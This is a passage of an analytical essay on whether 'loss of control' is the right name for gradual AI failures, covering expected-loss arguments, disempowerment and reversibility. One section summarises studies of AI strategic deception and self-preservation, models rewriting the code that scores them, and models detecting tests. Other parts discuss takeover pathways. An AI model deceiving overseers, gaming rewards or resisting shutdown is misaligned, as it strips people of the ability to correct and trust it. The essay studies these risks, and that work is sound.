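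But two of the 12 scenarios, both by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, unfold gradually, so slowness alone did not keep a scenario out. In one, people struggle to agree on when and how to shut down an automated "production web", and even the best outcome is decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues estimated its cost at $16.7 trillion by assuming a fall in world output like that of the Great Depression. This scenario resembles the end of case B.

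The other scenario concerns an email assistant that slowly makes its users more anxious and distrustful over several years, without anyone noticing the pattern. Stix and colleagues assumed that one more American adult in every hundred would develop an anxiety disorder, at a medical cost of $6.32 billion a year. The assistant's creators later wish they had asked people how they were feeling about their email. No AI goes rogue in this scenario, and one survey question would have given the creators a warning sign.

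These two stories have detail that most accounts of slow failure lack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets out a pathway for gradual loss of control, but it has only three steps: AI systems acquire general capabilities, they displace human labour, and people lose autonomy. Nobody could derive an alarm from that without first filling in the lenders, the forecasts and the officers who leave. If few people have done so, those who worry about slow failures are partly to blame for describing them too abstractly.

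The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a deeper doubt about planning from scenarios. It lists several ways that advanced AI could turn out badly and suggests that the most likely is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause. If so, planners who prepare for distinct scenarios will miss the most likely disaster. This is only a guess, and a plan can be useful even when events don't follow it. For example, staff who have practised working without one AI system will cope better when several fail for unrelated reasons. Still, the possibility of a hot mess is a reason not to treat any short list of scenarios as complete.

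*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most direct answer to the charge that this kind of planning suits only rogue AI. Gruetzemacher divides loss of control that people could still reverse, at extreme cost, into two types. In the adversarial type, an AI system deliberately works against human control. The accidental type arises from how systems and institutions interact. It includes gradual disempowerment and "slow capture", a loss of control over years as organisations come to depend on AI and their staff lose skills, which is almost exactly case B. For accidental failures he proposes circuit-breakers, automatic interventions set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

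Case B could have a circuit-breaker. If the lending model's refusals of people with irregular incomes passed a set share, their applications would go to officers and the ministry's model would stop using the lender's outputs. Nobody would have to declare an emergency. But Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers are meant for "things moving too fast or coupling too tightly", and case B involves only the tight coupling. They are also meant for a quick reset, which requires a working arrangement to return to. The lender still has one in the sixth year, but by the fifteenth the officers have retired and nobody would be there to review the applications. His paper leaves detection out of its scope, so somebody else would have to decide what trips the breaker, and early enough for it to help.

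The reply is also a better defence of scenarios than of the phrase. Most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed described outcomes such as blackouts and stolen billions without using the term "loss of control". The phrase adds a common heading under which a legislature can place duties. For that purpose it should be narrow enough to avoid false alarms, but a defender who also wants it to cover case B needs it to be broad. Apollo's three degrees are one way to meet both needs, if someone adds a degree that fits case B.

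## The reply that most of what is at stake lies in the worst outcomes

A defender of the name "loss of control" could admit that it makes people think of catastrophes and forget smaller failures, but argue that this is the right priority. Misaligned AI will mostly cause harm that people can notice, repair and pay for, but in a few cases the harm might be enormous and permanent. If those few cases account for most of the expected harm, officials should keep them in mind, and the name helps them do so.

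The reply concerns tail risk, the risk of unlikely but very severe outcomes. Its reasoning comes from philosophy and the economics of climate change, and some AI researchers use it to decide which failures to study. None of the writers discussed here uses it to defend the phrase "loss of control", but it could easily be extended to do so.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a danger is the sum of the sizes of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a government's advisers are assessing a new kind of AI system. They think there is a 90% chance that its faults will kill 1,000 people, a 5% chance that they will kill a million, a 0.1% chance that they will kill all 8 billion people alive, and a 4.9% chance that they will kill nobody.

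| Outcome | Probability | Expected deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 90% | 900 | 0.01% |
| 1 million deaths | 5% | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.1% | 8,000,000 | 99.4% |

An official who prepared only for the likeliest outcome would be dealing with about one expected death in 9,000.

The advisers' 0.1% is a guess, so it helps to know how wrong it could be before the conclusion changed. The two smaller outcomes contribute 50,900 expected deaths between them. Extinction contributes the same amount when

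p × 8,000,000,000 = 50,900, which gives p ≈ 0.0000064,

or about 6 in a million. The advisers could have overstated the chance of extinction 150 times over, and it would still account for half of the expected deaths.

Weighing outcomes by expected loss is different from planning for the worst one imaginable. The worst conceivable outcome can be a distraction, as Bareis and colleagues say, but only if it is improbable enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone adds less than a hundredth of an expected death.

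### Losses that nobody can undo

If only deaths count, extinction is 8,000 times as bad as the loss of a million people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that it is far worse, because it also prevents every later life. He took up a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

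Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). He got far larger figures by including space settlement and minds that run on computers, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

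Permanent losses also rule out the usual way of managing danger, which is to see what goes wrong, limit the damage and change the rules. Air-crash investigators can work this way because their findings can be applied to other aircraft. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn from a failure that leaves no opportunity to try again, so people have to take precautions before it happens. A defender of the phrase can take this as a reason to give such failures their own category.

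Bostrom's category includes more than extinction, however. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. For example, humanity could survive a collapse but never recover, or become rich and technologically advanced in a badly flawed way that cannot be fixed. Bostrom considered these outcomes roughly as serious as extinction. He also argued that since people may be mistaken about what a good future would be, they should preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. That ability is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

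### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what a government should do when it can't say how likely the worst outcomes are.

Whether the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as disasters get bigger. Adult height has a thin tail, so the chance of meeting someone three metres tall is small enough for a door-maker to ignore. In a fat tail, probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that each time a disaster doubles in size, its probability falls to a quarter while the harm it does grows fivefold. Each doubling then adds a quarter more to the expected loss than the last, and the total has no limit. Weitzman proved a more general version of this, which he called the dismal theorem. In his model, the probability of a disaster falls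 as a power of its size while the harm to people's welfare grows exponentially, so the expected loss is again unlimited.

He expected fat tails wherever people face a danger outside their experience. People can learn a good deal about common outcomes from past observations, but very little about extreme ones. An analyst who isn't sure how widely outcomes can vary has to allow for enormous variation, and this uncertainty fattens the tail.

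An analyst can easily remove the infinity by capping the possible loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the cap or cutoff is. Weitzman also objected to treating a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, noted that the theorem relies on strong risk aversion as well as fat tails.

Weitzman treated possible catastrophes differently depending on whether past cases could be used to estimate their probability. Astronomers can use records of past asteroid collisions to estimate the chance of a very large one fairly well, and it is tiny. Climate change has no such record, and from the available studies he roughly estimated a 1% chance of eventual warming above 20°C. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, but judged climate change more worrying than any of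 them. By his test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of earlier cases from which to estimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

He recommended that researchers spend less effort refining estimates of the most likely outcomes and more understanding the extreme ones, and that they study emergency measures in advance. A defender could describe much of the work on loss of control the same way.

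### How AI researchers use the argument

Bengio and colleagues come close to this reasoning in the second International AI Safety Report, which calls loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The report makes no policy recommendations, though, and the quoted section covers only active loss of control.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more explicit in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). They limit their study to power-seeking AI, meaning systems that gather resources, preserve themselves and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They chose it because they think it would have the most severe and irreversible consequences, since a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

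That comparison is reasonable, but it compares faulty AI systems only with each other. Uuk and colleagues do not compare power-seeking AI with the slow failure in case B, where no system resists correction and recovery is hard because the people who could do the work have retired. Their study excludes this kind of passive loss of control, so it does not test whether it would be less severe or easier to reverse.

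### The evidence for power-seeking AI

The study is still the most systematic check on whether the catastrophe in this argument is more than speculation. Uuk and colleagues used published threat models to list eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, then assessed 19 empirical studies of those properties. Some studies cover several properties, so there are 25 assessments in total.

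| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
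| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the score used to train it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in pursuit of some aim | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three authors independently judged each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether the study measures the intended property and not another one, such as memory in a test meant for deception. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each study as reasonable, a case for caution, or insufficient on each kind of validity.

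Uuk and colleagues rated a study's evidence speculative if it received even one "insufficient" mark. If most of its marks were "cautious", they rated the property weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the study had found against it. If most were "reasonable", they rated the property highly plausible or highly implausible. They then combined the studies of each property.

They summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which means that some evidence supports the danger but has serious weaknesses. It is not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies got the top mark for external validity, and the only "highly" verdict was for a finding that models lacked situational awareness.

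Two of the experiments show why the verdict is so guarded. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that offered more and more chances to cheat. Some of the models then rewrote the code that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not fully remove the behaviour. But it happened in fewer than 1% of trials, after training designed to bring it out. Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models in a scenario where they faced shutdown, and some acted to preserve themselves. Harmful action was the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the scenario may have tested problem-solving more than any tendency towards self-preservation.

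Stricter marking would make most of the properties speculative, though strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. More generous marking would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible and change the verdict on situational awareness from negative to positive. Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking results, and even these supported only a weak verdict. The three raters also used AI-generated critiques of the studies and had no strict rule against letting these influence their marks.

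Better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties. A convincing test of whether an AI system could escape and survive on the open internet would have to give it the chance to do so, and no responsible researcher would run one. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against reading weak evidence as a sign that the ability is absent. They also think a risk with a complicated chain of causes will tend to look less well supported than an equally dangerous risk with a simple chain.

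The verdict is also dated, because the paper was published in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025. It has dated most clearly on situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence up to December 2025, found that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning about whether the task was checking if it would do badly on purpose. The hacks and edited logs that Piper described in September 2026 also took place outside the laboratory, where the evidence from all 19 studies was weakest. The verdict would probably be firmer if the same assessment were made of today's systems.

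None of this shows that "weakly plausible" means 0.1% or any other number. But the worst outcome dominates the advisers' table unless its probability is below about 6 in a million. Putting it that low would take great confidence, given that models have already shown most of the component behaviours in some form.

### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) would object to the 0.1% itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not base policy on them.

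Forecasters usually justify a probability from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. They can also deduce one from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median expert forecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to make out on the published graph.

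Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

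In the advisers' table, extinction accounts for more than 99% of expected deaths if its probability is 0.38%, but only 14% if its probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use 1% and one in a million as an example of two forecasts that track records can't decide between, and the break-even point of 6 in a million lies between them. The reply therefore holds across most of the range over which forecasters disagree, but fails below the break-even point.

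Defenders can answer that someone who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or one in a million has no grounds for acting as though it were one in a million. Bostrom made a related point about reassuring analyses. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about 10 in a million, which is above the break-even point, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom on this and reply that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the final figure is still a guess.

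They are more persuasive about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do must be able to explain why, especially to those the restriction hurts. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt many companies and researchers because of a disputed number. Bostrom shared part of this concern and warned that people could use speculative dangers to justify oppressive security bureaucracies.

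The strength of the objection depends on what a government uses the argument to justify. Calling a danger "loss of control" restricts nobody, and a duty to report incidents is far less burdensome than a ban on open models. Uuk and colleagues avoid probabilities for much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor, and conclude that governments should fund better tests and monitoring without diverting resources from dangers with stronger evidence. Those terms can justify attention to catastrophe, but very burdensome measures would need a stronger case.

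### Tiny chances and very large futures

Expected-loss reasoning gives strange results when the possible loss is large enough. Suppose somebody thinks of a far-fetched way AI might prevent all 10¹⁶ of Bostrom's future lives, with a probability of one in a billion. The expected loss is 10 million lives, more than everything in the advisers' table combined. By this reasoning, anyone could redirect a government's priorities with an unlikely story, as long as the stakes in it were high enough. Philosophers call the willingness to accept this "fanaticism."

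Bostrom acknowledged in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for his kind of reasoning. Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted he had no full answer. He thought people would have to judge how much they really knew about each danger.

A defender of the phrase can avoid most of the difficulty by counting only people alive now, as the table does. Its break-even point of 6 in a million is low, but it is thousands of times higher than one in a billion, and serious forecasters have given estimates well above that break-even point.

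Counting only living people also helps against the philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, who accepts expected-value reasoning but doubts that preventing extinction is worth as much as Bostrom claimed. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century. If both stay the same for ever, the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

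A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth only four centuries, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival gives them this century and the expected value of everything after it, which together come to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r*, or *fv*. The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century's value. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but whatever they save is also likely to be lost sooner.

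The gain is larger if later centuries are better than earlier ones, though a higher estimate of risk still reduces it. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the larger figures is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a very low level, but he finds little support for this.

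His argument barely changes the advisers' table. Even at a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, which is more than the 8 billion deaths in the bottom row. But he does undermine the claim that a tiny reduction in risk must outweigh any ordinary good.

A defender who appeals to the long future also has a reason to take slow failures seriously, though Thorstad does not draw this conclusion. He notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people often ignore background risk, the dangers that remain after they have dealt with the one in question. If people stop a rogue AI this century but gradual disempowerment threatens them in every later one, they have saved less than they thought. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk in each later century from 20% to 2% makes surviving this one worth 50 centuries instead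 of five.

### A second route to the same end

The advisers' table does not list causes of death. Suppose that the 0.1% chance of extinction came entirely from a rogue AI, and that the advisers now add a second route to extinction. People hand over more and more decisions for decades, as in case B, until they depend on systems that no longer keep them alive. If the advisers also give this route a probability of 0.1%, each route contributes 8 million expected deaths, just under half of the total.

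The argument that put rogue AI at 99% now gives it the same weight as a slow failure. Expected loss depends only on how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, not on whether it takes an evening or fifteen years, or whether any machine resisted. The argument therefore supports attention to catastrophe, but does not by itself justify singling out rogue AI.

The balance changes quickly if the two probabilities differ:

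| Chance of extinction by the slow route | Rogue AI's share of expected deaths | Slow route's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. The advisers could be wrong by a factor of 100 when comparing extinction with ordinary accidents and still reach the same conclusion, but an error of a factor of ten is enough to reverse the order of two routes to extinction. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely. Uuk and colleagues assessed only one of the routes, so their verdict can't be used to compare the two. Their warning about complicated chains of causes probably applies even more strongly to the other route, which involves thousands of institutions.

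The climate catastrophe Weitzman wrote about would unfold slowly. He considered whether this made it less serious, since people would have more time to learn and change course. But he pointed out that past emissions commit the world to centuries of further warming, so by the time people have learned enough, it may be too late to act. Case B has a similar problem, because the staff who could take over from the lending model leave while others are still learning that it is faulty.

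The result also depends on what the advisers count. Nobody dies in case B as described, so it would score zero in a table of deaths, even if the same thing happened everywhere and permanently. By Bostrom's definition, though, a world in which people survived but could never again direct their own institutions might be an existential catastrophe. Officials who count only deaths will leave out that outcome however it comes about, including when a rogue AI takes power and lets everyone live.

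The argument would also make Case A less important. Stix and colleagues estimate that human extinction would cost about 240 times as much as the blackouts in their similar scenario. If most of what is at stake lies in the worst outcomes, a runaway grid agent matters mainly as a warning of a much larger disaster.

A defender who wants the argument to favour rogue AI has to add a further claim. They could claim that rogue AI is more likely, that its results would be worse or harder to reverse, or that it would be easier to prevent. Uuk and colleagues suggest the second when they say that a system which resists correction is harder to recover from. As an example of the third, if a year's budget for shutdown tests would halve the danger from rogue AI, it would prevent 4 million expected deaths. If the same money would reduce the danger from slow failures by only a tenth, it would prevent 800,000,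 and the tests should come first.

But this last argument is about what governments can do, not what is at stake, so it belongs with the reply about concrete scenarios. It also needs care, because money for preventing existential catastrophe could flow, as Bostrom feared, to lesser risks that established researchers can study with familiar methods. And once a government has paid for the obvious tests, it might achieve more by spending the next year's budget on the slow route.

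The even split assumes that the slow route ends as badly and as permanently as the fast one. If the slow route usually stopped while people could still recover, most of its 8 million expected deaths would drop out of the total, and rogue AI would again account for nearly all of it.

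## The reply that slow failures end in irreversible loss of control

According to this reply, slow failure has the same outcome as rogue AI. People who keep handing decisions to AI will at some point be unable to take them back, and they will then have lost control in the strictest sense. "Loss of control" would therefore be an accurate name for case B as well, even if it only became accurate in the fifteenth year.

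The reply has two versions. In one, slow delegation makes it easier for an AI system to take over, so case B turns into case A on a much larger scale. In the other, no AI takes over, but the delegation becomes permanent. Some of the researchers who describe these processes also discuss what "loss of control" should mean, but none of them uses this argument to defend the phrase, so using their work that way is an inference.

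### Delegation that opens the way to a takeover

In its October 2023 discussion paper, the UK government named two things that could contribute to loss of control: people handing over important decisions, and AI systems actively seeking influence. It added that the two are "not mutually exclusive", because a system that already has significant control could more easily gain the rest.

Suppose in the twelfth year of case B the ministry replaces its budget model with an agent that can move money between accounts, and this agent turns out to pursue the wrong goal. A rogue agent in the first year would have had to break into the payment system, but this one already has the passwords, and officials can't disconnect it without stopping people's pensions.

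Stix and colleagues call this kind of situation a "state of vulnerability". A capable AI system has enough resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a catalyst is missing. They compare it to a fully wired bomb that nobody has set off. Society can reach this state if people grant the access because the system is useful, because competitors are doing the same, or because they misjudge what it can do. An AI system may also obtain the access itself, for example by exploiting a software flaw.

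The catalyst is a malfunction, either misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", a fault with no unintended goal behind it. When users asked some older language models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but nobody can prove in advance that a complicated system has no such faults. Stix and colleagues therefore think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and think most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

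The comparison with dice works only if the odds stay roughly the same. If the chance of a catalyst is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. But if engineers halve that 1% each year, the total never reaches 2%, however long people wait. Stix and colleagues argue that any change in a system's abilities, setting or permissions creates a new set of risks, which is a reason to doubt that the odds would fall like this. That is plausible for products that developers update all the time. But much of their conclusion follows from their definition of a state of vulnerability, which already includes enough access to cause a disaster once something goes wrong. They present this part of their work as theoretical and partly speculative. They call lasting safety in a state of vulnerability "highly improbable" but give no numerical estimate of the risk.

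They also describe a "suspended" loss of control, in which the disaster is coming but hasn't happened yet, perhaps because safeguards are holding or because a system is still gathering resources, and people might not know which. This resembles a slow failure, although their report excludes human disempowerment from its scope.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes a slow catastrophe that depends on a trigger. She contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden disaster caused by an extremely capable AI, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until an event that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

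Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are busy with their own emergencies and the public no longer trusts them, so they fail to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

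Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its effects would be permanent, because countries recovered from it.

Her scenario also may not fit every definition of "loss of control." After months of blackouts and war, few AI systems might still be running. People would have lost control of their future, which is enough for the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, but it might not be for one that requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control.

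### Delegation that becomes permanent by itself

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a rogue system or a triggering event. They first ask why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these systems have always needed people in order to function. This dependence protects people, but it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

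About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% of output is consumer spending. Companies pay workers because they need them, and those workers are also customers whose wishes companies have to meet. If AI does most of the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that insists on careful human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so skills may decline before AI can fully replace them.

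In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Rising incomes would hide the change. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems can now create, pass on and select ideas, so a harmful idea could spread without people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later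 models. Even models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Governments that live on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need their taxes less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less. It might also be able to detect and stop protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain existing law.

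Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these systems corrects another, as when a government regulates a market, the correction often moves the problem somewhere else. Suppose wages collapse and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can eat, but the state now supports its citizens instead of depending on them, which gives it more power over them. If the state also restricts manipulative AI content, officials decide what citizens may read. Giving voters more control over the state would help check this power, but it would also expose the state to AI's influence on public opinion. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their gains on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

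The self-employed woman whom the lending model wrongly refuses in case B could normally try another lender, talk to a journalist or write to her member of parliament. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the other lender uses a similar model, an AI system chooses which stories people see, and the member of parliament asks an AI adviser whether the refusals are justified. The lender, the journalist and the member of parliament could still help her, but each has less reason to and is less likely to find out that she is right.

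Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, but they do not estimate how strong the incentives are or how long the process would take. They say the process could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, but that people can still prevent it.

### A model of reversal

A society can depend heavily on AI without having permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. The second condition is harder to establish.

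Imagine a large number of societies that have all delegated as much as the one in case B. Each year, each society has some chance of taking control back, and those that succeed keep it. If the chance is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the share that still hasn't recovered after *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the chance of recovery stays at 10% a year, about 4% of societies (0.9³⁰) have not recovered after 30 years, and every society recovers eventually. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each year, about 81% never recover. The table shows three other patterns.

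| Yearly chance of taking control back | Not recovered after 10 years | Not recovered after 30 years | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each year | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year | 51% | 37% | 36% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each year, but never drops below 1% | 78% | 63% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each year | 57% | Under 1% | 0% |

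Some societies stay stuck for ever only if their yearly chances of recovery shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. When the chance halves each year, the total never exceeds 20%. With a minimum chance of 1% a year, the total grows without limit, so every society eventually recovers. But recovery would be very slow. About 38% of the societies would still be stuck after 80 years, a lifetime for the people who saw the loss begin, and about 4% would still be stuck after 300 years.

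The reply therefore requires both that control gets harder to regain as delegation continues and that nothing stops the chance of regaining it from falling towards zero. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

### Whether reversal gets harder

The UK government made the first claim in 2023, when it expected human control to become harder to keep or restore as the economy came to depend on AI, partly because AI might change complicated systems in ways that made removing the AI risky. Sahoo describes a similar process, in which people lose skills as they delegate, can't challenge decisions without those skills, and so can't undo the delegation.

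There is some evidence for the early links in this chain. The doctors who became worse at spotting tumours after working with AI support had lost some of the skill they would need to work alone. But Klarna could rebuild its customer service staff because plenty of people could still do the work. The two examples are consistent with the chance of reversal starting high and declining, but neither shows how quickly it declines or whether the decline ever stops.

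Research on individuals doesn't settle this either. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and an AI adviser. The person's reliance grows with use and fades with disuse, but the model leaves out the loss of skill. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for signs of disempowerment, and treats the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural than what happens to a single user.

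Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed case against the claim in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. The societies they describe barely resist as they move towards disaster, whereas real societies have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

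But resistance may not reverse automation. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. He also expects AI to create a group of workers, investors and companies whose incomes depend on it and who would defend further automation.

Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer. They accept that societies have changed radically within a few years and that brutal regimes have fallen. But those regimes still relied on people, and collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This reliance worked like the model's 1% minimum, and AI could remove it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, past revolutions are poor evidence about the future, because they all happened while regimes still relied on people. For the same reason, history can't confirm their prediction.

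Differences between countries might also keep reversal possible. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, while Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. They would then be less able to lead, but a small country that had kept its loan officers could still train loan officers in another country.

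Even entrenched systems can change after an upheaval. Jedlička's own example of lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo, is the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than 20 incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them replace the rest. The chance of reversal may therefore stay low for years and then jump in a crisis, a pattern that no row in the table captures.

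Case B therefore looks less final. Its loan officers have retired by the fifteenth year, but a government could train new ones while the AI kept running, and move a twentieth of the applications to them each year. This would be slow and expensive, but nobody would have to stop wages or pensions. The government would first have to know that the model was faulty, be able to pay for the training, and care enough about the people being refused loans. Kulveit and colleagues' three mechanisms threaten these conditions. Changes in culture could keep the fault hidden, changes in the economy could make human officers seem unaffordable, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might not care enough to help them.

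There is reasonable evidence that organisations find it harder to take work back the longer they have delegated it. But the reply also depends on the claim that a whole society's chance of taking work back would fall towards zero. That claim rests on an argument about incentives, and it might be true, but nobody has shown that it is.

### Other objections

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, raises doubts about the version that ends in a takeover. He distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment": domination, where AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where they take away people's ability to build a good life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. An AI system could gain a great deal of power without causing any of these, just as a researcher who cures cancer can grow rich without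 making anyone else powerless.

Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong assumptions about AI. Some systems would need goals that cover such vast scales and long periods that no amount of resources would be enough. They would also need to be much more capable than people and to gain more from force than from trade. He considers the existing arguments for such claims speculative.

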